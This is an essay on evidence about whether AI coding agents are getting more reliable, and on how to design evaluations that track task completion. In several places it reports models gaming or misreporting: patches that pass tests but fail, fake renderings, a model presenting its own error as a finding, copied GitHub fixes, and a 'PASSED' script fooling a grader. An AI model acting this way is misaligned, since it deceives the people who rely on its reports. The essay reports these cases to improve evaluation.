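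lc's report is better evidence than most complaints because the company compared models on the same private tests instead of relying on memory. But it covers only one product, in a field far from routine programming, and a product built around one model may not bring out the strengths of the next. METR's later review of pull requests gave lc some support, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest Claude model when lc wrote, got its higher test scores partly from patches that passed the tests but didn't work.

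By the following winter, many developers were describing a large change. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, surveyed more than 300 software developers, and most said they had moved from writing code to instructing agents. His *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* quotes a senior engineer who had been sceptical until trying Claude Code. In January, the engineer guessed that a task that used to take a week now took two days.

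Some months later the same engineer wrote that features built with Claude Code had twice crashed the company's product, and that their boss had threatened to fire the engineer if it happened again. The code looked reasonable but contained bugs that were hard to spot, and pressure to work faster made it easy to skip careful review. The engineer now writes most code by hand again and uses AI for narrow jobs such as tests and throwaway scripts.

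Both letters could be accurate. The agent could have finished features in two days but left bugs in them that surfaced weeks later. An early report of a large gain may therefore be right about how long the code took to seem finished, but leave out the time spent on later repairs.

One of Newport's readers enjoyed using Claude Code on a new project but had to redo most of its work on a complicated reinsurance system, where its changes for the biggest job "worked for this one case and broke all other cases". Another reader had built several new products with agents since January, using one company's agent to review another's work, and reported that everything ran well and some of the products earned money. Both accounts could be right, because new projects have fewer unwritten rules for an agent to break, and the second developer had also built much more checking into the process.

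The complaint in these accounts has also changed. lc objected that new models made little difference. Newport's correspondents mostly accept that agents let them produce code much faster, but object to what they later find in it.

### METR's randomised trial

Surveys and letters can't show whether developers are right about their own speed. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in an experiment for METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had known for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether developers could use AI tools on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

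Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their task times by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut them by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

Even after finishing the work, the 16 developers, who had moderate experience with AI, believed it had sped them up when it had slowed them down. This counts against one popular explanation of the complaint, that programmers resent or underrate these tools and so exaggerate how badly they do. Developers with that bias should have overestimated the slowdown.

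The trial shows that an expert's sincere and detailed estimate can be wrong even about whether a tool saves or loses time. That should make readers cautious about the Newport engineer's "week to two days" and Atlassian's ten hours. The trial does not establish that complaints understate failure, because it measured time, and a developer can misjudge time while remembering every bad patch. Waiting for an agent may feel shorter than typing. The 16 volunteers may also have been more optimistic than people who post complaints online.

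The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The setting was also unusual, because these developers had detailed knowledge of their projects that the agents lacked. Developers with that knowledge are the most likely to describe a small job as routine and to find that using an agent takes longer than doing it themselves.

### The follow-up and its missing tasks

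METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, lean towards a speedup:

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 study | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
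| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include the possibility of a slowdown, and METR considers the estimates a poor guide to the real effect. The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they might have been randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

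Such choices can erase a large gain from the data. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to two hours each. The total time falls from 100 hours to 76, a saving of 24%. If the developer doesn't submit those three tasks, the measured saving is zero.

The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count. One completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Some said the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, so work done faster wasn't always done to the same standard.

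METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. This is reasonable, since both the numbers and the developers' behaviour support it. Refusing paid work to keep using a tool is stronger evidence of its value than a good survey rating. But it is still evidence of what people believe or enjoy, and the first trial showed that their beliefs about speed could be badly wrong. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, which could describe a loss of speed or of comfort.

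### Who answers, and what they expect

Selection can bias surveys in either direction. Stack Overflow invited anyone to take part in its 2026 survey, and *The 2026 Developer Survey is now open for human developers only* (2026) asked people to share it widely. Our World in Data points out that frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. In 2026, 64% of respondents said they visited less for simple questions, so developers who now take all their questions to an AI may be missing from the results. A survey about AI can instead overrepresent AI users. The *State of Web Dev AI* survey collected answers from 7,258 developers in 2026, and its organizers warn, in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, that developers who already use and care about AI are probably more likely to fill it in.

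People who dislike the tools also stop using them, which makes the remaining users look more satisfied. If 60 of an agent's 100 users like it and 20 of the other 40 stop using it, its approval among users rises from 60% to 75% without anyone changing their mind. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 71% of daily users view AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. Some daily users may have come to like AI by using it, but the gap would also appear if people who disliked AI had stopped using it every day. Newport's engineer would have counted as an enthusiastic daily user in January but might not be a daily user now.

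Developers may also dislike AI for reasons unrelated to its failures. Almost 59% of respondents to a Stack Overflow survey gave a reason for deliberately avoiding AI at work or in their studies. Antipov reports that the most common reason, at 17.1%, was the fear of losing their skills or training their own replacement.

Skill and practice also affect what people report. DevOps Paradox's *DOP 365* (2026) summarizes a DORA report from May in which productivity dips for the first one to three months after an organization adopts AI, then rises. A developer who gives up on an agent after two weeks could honestly report that it slowed the work down, while a colleague who kept using it could report the opposite a year later. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), a smaller survey on learning, 47% of weekly users said that not trusting the results was a barrier to learning with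 AI, compared with 38% of daily users. People may learn with practice which requests an agent handles well, or those who trust it less may use it less. A single survey can't show which explanation is right.

Developers' expectations rise as well. A tool that completed half of a small feature might have impressed a developer in early 2025, when most respondents to Stack Overflow's survey didn't use agents, but the same result would annoy that developer in late 2026. Developers also give agents harder work as the agents improve, so a complaint that an agent "still gets things wrong" is weak evidence about the trend in reliability unless the same kind of request failed in both years.

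### When the product really did change

Some complaints that a model has got worse are correct. In August 2025 many users said that Claude's answers had got worse. In September Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which traced the problem to faults in the systems that run the model.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change on August 29 made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so the fault could affect one developer repeatedly and a colleague not at all.

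The second fault occasionally made the model favour words it should almost never produce. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in replies, and others got obvious syntax errors in code. The third disrupted the step that picks out the most likely next words. Anthropic said it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load. It also admitted that its evaluations had missed the degradation users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

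Something similar happened in the spring of 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April, Anthropic traced another wave of complaints to three changes in its products:

- On March 4 it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits. It reversed this on April 7.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug made Claude lose its earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive.
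- From April 16 to April 20, an instruction to write less, combined with other changes to the prompt, made its code worse.

These changes did not affect Anthropic's API, which other companies' programs use to access the model. An evaluator who tested Claude through the API would therefore have found no decline in the same week that a developer rightly complained about Claude Code, and both would have called the product by the same name.

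One developer can rarely tell such a fault from bad luck. Suppose an agent normally fails at 5% of tasks and a fault doubles this to 10%. A developer who gives it 40 tasks a week would see about four failures instead of two. But even without the fault, they would see four or more failures in about one week out of seven by chance. A thousand such developers would together see about 4,000 failures a week instead of 2,000, a difference far too large to be luck. A sudden rise in complaints from many independent users is therefore much more informative than any single complaint. However, people who have just read complaints that Claude has got worse may blame an ordinary mistake on the supposed decline.

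These episodes lasted days or weeks, and Anthropic fixed them, so they don't support the broader claim that newer models are worse than older ones.

### What benchmarks miss

Developers' complaints can reveal that a product has changed sooner than benchmark scores can. Companies usually publish scores when they release a model, whereas developers use the product every day, at its default settings and in whatever condition the servers are in. Users noticed both waves of trouble at Anthropic before the company had explained them, and in the first case its evaluations had failed to find the problem.

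Developers also report what happens after an agent's work is accepted. A benchmark run ends with grading, but Newport's engineer learned about two failures when the product crashed. Another of Newport's readers used Claude Fable to fix a nasty bug in an unfamiliar part of a project, spent several days reviewing the change, and got it through a strict code review. A week later, the same reader could barely explain the fix to a manager. The fix would pass every grader discussed so far. The problem would appear only when somebody had to change that code again and nobody on the team understood it.

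Surveys can show who does the work of correcting AI-generated code. If Atlassian's finding about engineering leaders holds up, other people spend some of the time that developers save. Neither a benchmark nor a developer's own estimate of hours saved would include that extra work.

Developers' reports also show which tasks they choose to give AI. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, most AI users had it write code in areas they knew well, and only about 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems that customers depend on. Developers seem to limit agents to work where they can judge the result and a mistake does little harm. Failure rates from real use therefore leave out much of the work where developers expect failure to do serious harm.

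The most useful reports describe a particular request in enough detail for someone else to try it. Twiss's complaint about the missing column came from one developer, but other people can run the same request on any model and count the results. The reinsurance developer described a change that fixed one case and broke the others. That could also become a test if the developer recorded the request, the state of the code, the product version and the cases that broke.

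## Records of task success over time

The developer with the reinsurance system could keep that failed request and run it on every new model until an agent handled all the cases. A few organizations have done something similar with larger collections of real work. Because their records cover jobs that somebody wanted done, they are more relevant to the complaint than most benchmark scores. But in most of these records, something besides the model also changed between measurements.

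### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI estimates how often coding agents finish the jobs its own researchers give them. It published its latest figures in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates of success without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
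| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents improved a lot between the spring and October, but they still usually couldn't finish a three-hour job alone. Their success rate in the shorter band doubled from 23% to 46%.

Success varied more with the kind of work than with the date. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. This 54-point difference is more than twice the gain in either row of the table.

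OpenAI described its method in an earlier report from September, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). It used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have taken. It included only tasks whose true outcome it could find, and left out those where the classifier was uncertain. OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison, so some of these details may have changed.

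Leaving out unclear cases could make agents look better than they are. Suppose 100 tasks have clear outcomes and 46 succeeded. If another 50 have unclear outcomes and only 10 of those succeeded, the true success rate is 56 out of 150, or 37%, rather than 46%. The classifier could also miss silent failures, because a researcher who accepts a wrong result and moves on may leave a log that looks like success. Neither problem would create a rising trend unless the share of unclear or unnoticed failures changed.

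A bigger threat to the trend is that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, as OpenAI itself cautioned. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the gain. This effect could be large because success rates differ so much between kinds of work. If agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of serving-code jobs, an increase in monitoring from 10% to 50% of the tasks would raise overall success from 30% to 52%, about as much as the two-to-four-hour figure rose.

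The mix may have shifted in this direction, since OpenAI's September report names monitoring as one of the kinds of work for which researchers' use of agents had grown notably since January. But the report also found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Comparing tasks of similar length removes part of the problem, and success rose in both length bands. Agents probably improved at least somewhat, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the 23 points come from better agents.

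The November figures also count only tasks completed without human help as successes. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. If OpenAI had included these, the success rate for those months would have been more than twice as high. A researcher who had to correct the model once during a six-hour task probably wouldn't consider the task a failure.

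The September report also has cruder evidence that is closer to routine work. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical support also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that picked up the questions. Falling attendance doesn't show how often an agent's answers are right, since researchers may now ask an agent first simply because it is always available. But researchers who kept getting bad answers would presumably have gone back to their colleagues.

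The Rundown AI reports that when OpenAI interviewed its researchers, they also criticized agents' research judgment and objected to "AI slop". Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. An agent can be worth that much to a researcher even if it fails at half of its long tasks, particularly when the researcher can run several at once. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at the same time.

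Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development work led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a person, and relies partly on ratings that Claude produced. This share differs from a success rate because it can rise when staff give Claude more to do, even if Claude succeeds no more often at the tasks it gets.

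### The Remote Labor Index

One way to rule out a change in task mix is to give every new model the same work. The Remote Labor Index does this with 240 real freelance projects that professionals have already completed. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the index with Scale AI. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes how it works. The projects came from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and were worth more than $144,000 in total. The agent gets the client's brief and input files and has to produce everything the client asked for.

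Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. It is very close to a measure of end-to-end success because nearly finished work earns no credit.

| Date | Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
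| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Anthropic reported the 41.3% figure when it released Fable 5.2, along with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On 240 projects, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is an increase from 6 acceptable results to about 99. The newer figure has a margin of error of about six points either way, so chance can't account for the increase.

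The first successes were also on cheaper jobs. Scale AI reports that Manus, the best agent in 2025, earned $1,720 from six projects, an average of less than $300 each, compared with about $600 across the index. Of the failed submissions at that time, 45.6% fell short of a professional standard. Another 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with videos cut short, source files missing or folders left empty. A client would notice an empty folder at once, but might need expertise to see what is wrong with a design that looks finished.

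The harness and budget changed along with the models. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, took screenshots, checked them against the brief and returned the work with a list of problems. This repeated until the second agent accepted the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project because its tokens cost more, while the other models could spend $50. Its lead over Opus 4.8 therefore doesn't come from the model alone, and some of the progress since Opus 4.6 presumably comes from adding the second agent.

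The July round was also incomplete, because US export controls interrupted the testing of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects. It had completed about 35 of those 218. If it had failed the remaining 22, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well above the other models' rates.

Human judging is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tested whether AI judges could replace it. It calibrated an automated judge on older models and then applied it to newer ones. The judge ranked the models roughly correctly, but overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. On one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake renderings, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the object's shape.

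If an AI judge scores last year's models accurately but this year's too highly, the record will show progress even when there is none. This problem can affect any record that relies on an AI judge, including OpenAI's. OpenAI's classifier had an easier task in one respect, because OpenAI kept only tasks with a true outcome to check against, whereas a judge of freelance work has to decide whether a client would be happy with a video or a building plan. But OpenAI would still need people to recheck a sample from each period to rule out this drift.

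The index is much less informative about routine programming. Its projects cover 23 fields, including data analysis and web applications but also 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video and audio. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. We also can't use these results to work out a failure rate for short jobs. That would require longer tasks to be harder, which is the assumption behind time horizons, and 新智元 reports that it did not hold on the index.

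### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a plan to test AI on tasks that the organization's staff do regularly and to repeat the tests as models improve. In the first attempt, AI failed at every task.

Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers and the design of research projects. Six models received about as much context as a new employee would, along with their own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task, without human help.

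Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, each averaging 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported averages of 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. But none of the six models in that round met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

These results are compatible because the averages are grades, not completion rates. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a grade of 65% means the work met 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge an employee. Only work that scores 100% is good enough to hand over entirely. Suppose every task has ten items and a model meets nine of them each time. Its average grade is 90%, but it has completed no tasks. If its successor meets all ten, the average grade rises by ten points and the completion rate rises from zero to 100%.

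A grade is therefore a poor guide to how close a model is to taking over a task. It may rise for years before any task becomes safe to delegate, and then several may become safe at once. The items a model still misses may also be the hardest or most important. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Nobody should publish a report with a mistake like that, even if it is clear, well organized and nicely illustrated.

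Upwork's test of agents uses a rule between a grade and Epoch's requirement of 100%. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes 322 real jobs that freelancers had completed and clients had accepted. Experts wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and sorted them by importance. To complete a job, an agent had to meet every critical criterion, but some of the others were optional. This seems closer to how a client decides, since most people will accept work with a small flaw but not a missing feature.

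Epoch's standard may be stricter than many developers need. In November, two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as an outside contractor would, but not as well as Epoch expects of its own staff. In October, models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment.

Eleven tasks are also too few to measure a completion rate precisely. If they were a random sample of Epoch's work, a model with a true completion rate of 24% would still fail all 11 about one time in twenty. Failing all 11 therefore rules out a high completion rate but not a modest one.

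The 11 tasks were not a random sample, because Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try and that Epoch now partly automates in its daily work. Leaving out solved tasks makes sense if the aim is to find what AI can't yet do, but it helps keep the completion rate at zero however much models improve. It also hides the progress that people who delegate small jobs would notice first.

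Fable's rise from 65% to 82% in about a month suggests that the newer version's work needs less correction, if Epoch used the same tasks and graded them equally strictly. GPT-6.2 Astra's average was the same as its predecessor's. It roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but the two models differed by 17 points on real work. This difference might help explain why some developers see a new release as a big improvement and others barely notice it.

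### Why a merge rate is not a success rate

Pull requests on GitHub could provide a longer record. Many agents open them under their own names or leave a signature, and anyone can see whether a project merged the change. The work is more ordinary than an 11-hour freelance project, since it includes small fixes and documentation. But the merge rate, the share of these pull requests that projects accept, doesn't measure several things that matter to the person who asked for the work.

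Suppose developers run an agent on 100 small tasks. They throw away 30 results and open pull requests for the other 70. Projects merge 60 of these, but people repair 25 of them first. Of the 35 merged without repairs, five turn out to be wrong a few weeks later. The merge rate is 60 out of 70, or 86%, while the agent's unaided success rate is 30 out of 100, or 30%.

The merge rate can also fall as agents improve. If the developers in this example come to trust the agent more, they may open 85 pull requests instead of 70, including many they would once have thrown away. If projects merge 65 of them, the merge rate drops to 76%, even though more of the agent's work is used.

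A rejected pull request isn't always a failure, because a project may turn down a good change when someone else has already fixed the bug or nobody has time to review it. Maintainers in METR's study turned down about a third of the patches written by humans. A developer working alone, by contrast, can merge an agent's change without reading it.

Researchers can learn more from what happens after merging. They can count how often projects revert, or undo, a change. Most mistakes don't lead to a revert, though, because developers who find one often fix it with another change. Researchers can instead measure survival, the share of an agent's lines that are still in the program after some months. Survival reflects later repairs, but code can also disappear because the product changed, or survive because nobody uses it. In the online shop, the block on second reminders could survive for years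 if the affected customers never complained.

These rates are therefore easier to interpret alongside the same figures for human changes of similar size in the same projects. Even that comparison can mislead, because people choose which tasks to give an agent. If they give it the easy ones, it could have a higher merge rate and fewer reverts than human developers while being worse at every kind of task.

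### Where the records agree

All three main records rose in 2026, at least for the best models. OpenAI's rates could have risen partly because researchers delegated different work, but the Remote Labor Index kept its projects fixed and used human judges, and it rose the most. METR's time horizons and merge rates also rose, as did the Princeton reliability scores, though merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, and reliability more slowly than accuracy. Together, these results make it hard to argue that agents are only getting better at passing tests.

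The size of the improvement depends on whether one counts successes or failures. On the Remote Labor Index, the success rate rose about 17-fold in 13 months, but the failure rate fell by only 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7% of projects. A company that sells agents will naturally quote the rise in successes, while a developer who has to fix the agents' work will notice the smaller drop in failures.

All the records also show that, as of autumn 2026, the best agents failed at most of the substantial jobs people gave them to do alone. They failed at 54% and 65% of OpenAI's longer research tasks, 59% of the freelance projects, and everything in Epoch's test. Developers who say agents can't yet take over a day's work unsupervised are usually right.

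None of these records gives a failure rate for routine programming. The freelance projects and most of Epoch's tasks are much larger, and even the shorter of OpenAI's two task-length bands starts at two hours. METR's merge data do include small fixes, but the latest model they cover is from 2025. The limited evidence on small jobs is encouraging. Fewer OpenAI researchers ask colleagues for help with broken experiments, and Epoch has started to hand over its basic charts to AI.

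The chart task also shows how a record can stop covering routine work. Organizations that track the best models have little reason to keep measuring a job that an agent can do "most of the time", but that phrase could describe a success rate of 60% or 95%. Someone who makes ten charts a day would get four bad charts every day at 60% and one every two days at 95%.

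## How to design an evaluation that tracks whether tasks get done

Suppose a company with a few hundred developers wants to know whether agents finish more of its routine tasks than they did a year ago. It needs an evaluation that keeps testing small jobs even after the best models can usually do them. The evaluation also has to distinguish a real drop in failures from an apparent drop caused by easier tasks, a more lenient judge or luck.

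### Choosing the tasks

The company should start from what its developers ask for, in their own words. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions with the coding agent in JetBrains' programming tools. Bug fixes and new features make up 94% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro but only about 45% of these developers' messages. In many of the other messages, developers asked questions, planned a change, requested a review or told the agent to run something. Opening messages averaged 31 words, compared with 195 for an issue in the original SWE-bench. The mix of requests also differed across three public collections of sessions, so Slinko and colleagues advise evaluators to specify the use they care about and match its mix.

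The company behind the Cursor code editor built its own test, CursorBench, after noticing that public benchmark scores no longer matched how developers received new models. Some real requests are extremely short. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one CursorBench task that consists of an error trace and the word "fix". In another task, the user blames the wrong part of the program.

Filtering real requests can make the sample unrepresentative. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Harvest, a benchmark built from developers' requests to a coding assistant at Meta. Harvest includes only requests that led to a merged change after a single conversation. This makes the intended result clear but leaves out requests the assistant handled so badly that the developer gave up.

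*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 20,000 real sessions, 14,603 of them about code, and selects 300 that match the overall mix. It then narrows these to 129, partly by favouring tasks that separate stronger agents from weaker ones. Tasks that nearly every agent completes are therefore less likely to be kept, so the failure rate on the 129 tasks probably overstates the rate on everyday requests.

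The company should therefore draw requests at random, include work that developers chose to do by hand, and drop a task only if nobody could judge the result. Before any agent attempts a task, the developer who asked for it estimates how long a colleague who knows the code would need. The evaluator can then group tasks into those under 15 minutes, those between 15 minutes and an hour, and longer ones. Fixed weights for the groups give an overall rate that doesn't move just because developers start delegating harder work:

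overall success = sum over groups of (fixed weight × success rate in that group)

The success rate of the team described earlier fell from 84% to 74% although its agent had improved on both easy and hard tasks. If the team had fixed the weights at 90% for easy tasks and 10% for hard ones, the rate would have risen from 84% to 91.5%.

Someone also has to check that each task is fair. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired or dropped 480 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks. When they rewrote an instruction, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix wrote a solution from the new text alone. They kept the rewrite only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

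The company could use the same check to find requests that leave out something important. In the online shop, an engineer who saw only the request and the code would also fail to stop the duplicate emails properly. The evaluator should keep such tasks, because missing information is a common cause of real failures, and write down what the requester knew so that an agent that asks the right question gets an answer. The evaluator can then report the tasks that the agent completed without asking separately from those it completed after asking.

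### Frozen tasks and fresh ones

The company needs a fixed set of private tasks to compare models from different years on the same work. It also needs a fresh set every quarter, because developers' requests change and tasks leak into training data. A model can't have trained on requests made after its release.

Several public benchmarks already renew their tasks. SWE-rebench collects new GitHub issues automatically, runs each model five times, and flags any score that includes issues older than the model. The *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 Python tasks in monthly groups. SWE-bench-Live (2025) planned monthly updates and had 1,565 tasks by June 2025. *RealClawBench* (Lv, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is a live benchmark built from developers' sessions with the OpenClaw agent, so its tasks are closer to what people ask agents to do.

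The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) notes, however, that people can't sustain building and checking new tasks by hand, and that the quality of automatically collected tasks is hard to guarantee. The SWE-rebench paper warns that some of the benchmark's tasks may be unsolvable.

New tasks may also be easier or harder than old ones, so a score on this quarter's set isn't comparable with a score on last quarter's. The remedy is to run the old model on the new tasks:

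improvement = new model on fresh tasks − old model on the same fresh tasks

change in difficulty = old model on fresh tasks − old model on old tasks

Suppose the old model completed 88% of last quarter's tasks but completes only 84% of this quarter's, while a new model completes 90% of this quarter's. The new model is six points better on the same tasks. Comparing its 90% with the old model's 88% would show a gain of only two points, because the old model scores four points lower on this quarter's harder tasks.

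One old model isn't enough to link two sets. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for the same models on the old and new versions of its benchmark:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |

Cognition deliberately made version 2.0 harder, so scores were bound to fall. But converting scores between versions depends on which models were run on both. A future model's 40% on version 2.0 would convert to 49% on version 1.1 if the conversion used only Opus 5.5's results, and to 66% if it used only SWE-2's. Cognition should run several models on both versions, including some about as able as those it wants to compare.

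Old models also have to remain available. In a spring snapshot of SWE-rebench (2026), dozens of older entries have no score on the current tasks. Its operators had also removed worked examples and an 80-step limit from their harness. Both changes were sensible, but they make the new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. A company can guard against these problems by including an open-weight model, which it can store and rerun indefinitely, and by running both the old and new versions of its harness in any quarter when it makes a change.

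The company can also check for leakage by comparing results on the two sets. If a new model outscores the old one by ten points on frozen tasks but by only four on fresh tasks of similar kinds, the new model may have been trained on some of the frozen tasks.

### The model and the product

Testing every model in the same pinned harness shows whether the model has improved. But developers use the model through a product with its own harness, default settings and occasional faults. The company should test both, and retest the product every week or so on a small set of tasks. The *Key Findings* page from Princeton University recommends regular retesting to catch silent degradation. A weekly test might have revealed Anthropic's two waves of faults while they were happening.

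On 57 SWE-rebench tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 65.3% in the benchmark's own minimal harness, at $1.12 a task, while Claude Code, with Opus 4.6 as its main model, solved 58.4% at $4.91. The gap is about four tasks, so it could be chance, but the benchmark's operators noticed a likely cause. Products built for conversation sometimes ask a question or wait for confirmation, which ends an automated run without a patch. A developer would have answered, which is another reason to prepare answers for agents that ask questions.

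The pinned test also needs protection against cheating. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the human fix from GitHub on 351 tasks it appeared to solve. When they blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. They also wrote a script that fixed no bugs and instead replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED", and the original grader gave it full marks. Their new version lets the agent connect only to the model during a run, then grades its patch on a clean copy of the code. For the product test, the company should allow normal internet access, as developers have, and choose bugs with no public fix.

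### Judging the results

An evaluation can run automated tests on all the work, but the developer who made the request, or a colleague who will maintain the code, should decide whether it is acceptable. These reviewers should judge a mix of agent and human work without knowing who or what produced it. In METR's review, maintainers also rejected good human work, so an agent's rejection rate means little without a human rate for comparison.

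If judges reject about 10% of good human work, the company needs about 140 examples of such work to measure that rate to within five percentage points. The examples should be changes that have worked in practice for some months.

Judges also accept bad work, so the company should have a specialist examine a random sample of accepted results much more closely. Suppose judges reject 20 of 400 results, and the specialist audits 100 of the 380 they accepted and finds four wrong. That suggests the judges missed about 15 failures. If all 20 rejections were correct, the true failure rate would be nearly 9% instead of 5%.

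AI judges could do much of this scoring if people check them regularly. Shi and colleagues had two people score each result separately and a third settle the final score. Their AI judges didn't agree closely enough with those scores at first, so the researchers had to revise the judges' instructions over several rounds. Replacing a judge, even with a good one, can also make new scores hard to compare with old ones. Ehrenberg reports that switching from a single AI judge to a panel of two lowered scores on Senior SWE-Bench by about 4% on average. The company should therefore store every result so that a new judge can score the earlier ones too.

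### What to record about a failure

A pass rate counts a misplaced comma and a deleted database as one failure each. *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), by Princeton University researchers, recommends measuring how often an agent breaks its rules separately from how much harm results. The company could use three levels of severity: failures that take minutes to repair, failures that take hours, and failures that harm customers or can't be undone.

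For each failure, the evaluator should also record whether the agent disclosed it. The most useful figure for a developer is the share of work reported as complete that turns out to be wrong. In SWE-CoWork's simulated company, according to Xuan, 31% of the requirements that agents reported as completed failed their tests.

Finally, the company should count the minutes people spend writing the request, answering questions, checking the result and repairing it. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark of 109 tasks rebuilt from real conversations with agents, points out that evaluations rarely measure this effort. A product that completes 95% of small jobs after two rounds of correction may be worth less to a developer than one that completes 90% without correction.

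### How many tasks

Let p₁ be the old model's failure rate and p₂ the new model's. If each model attempts its own random sample of tasks, the number each one needs is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

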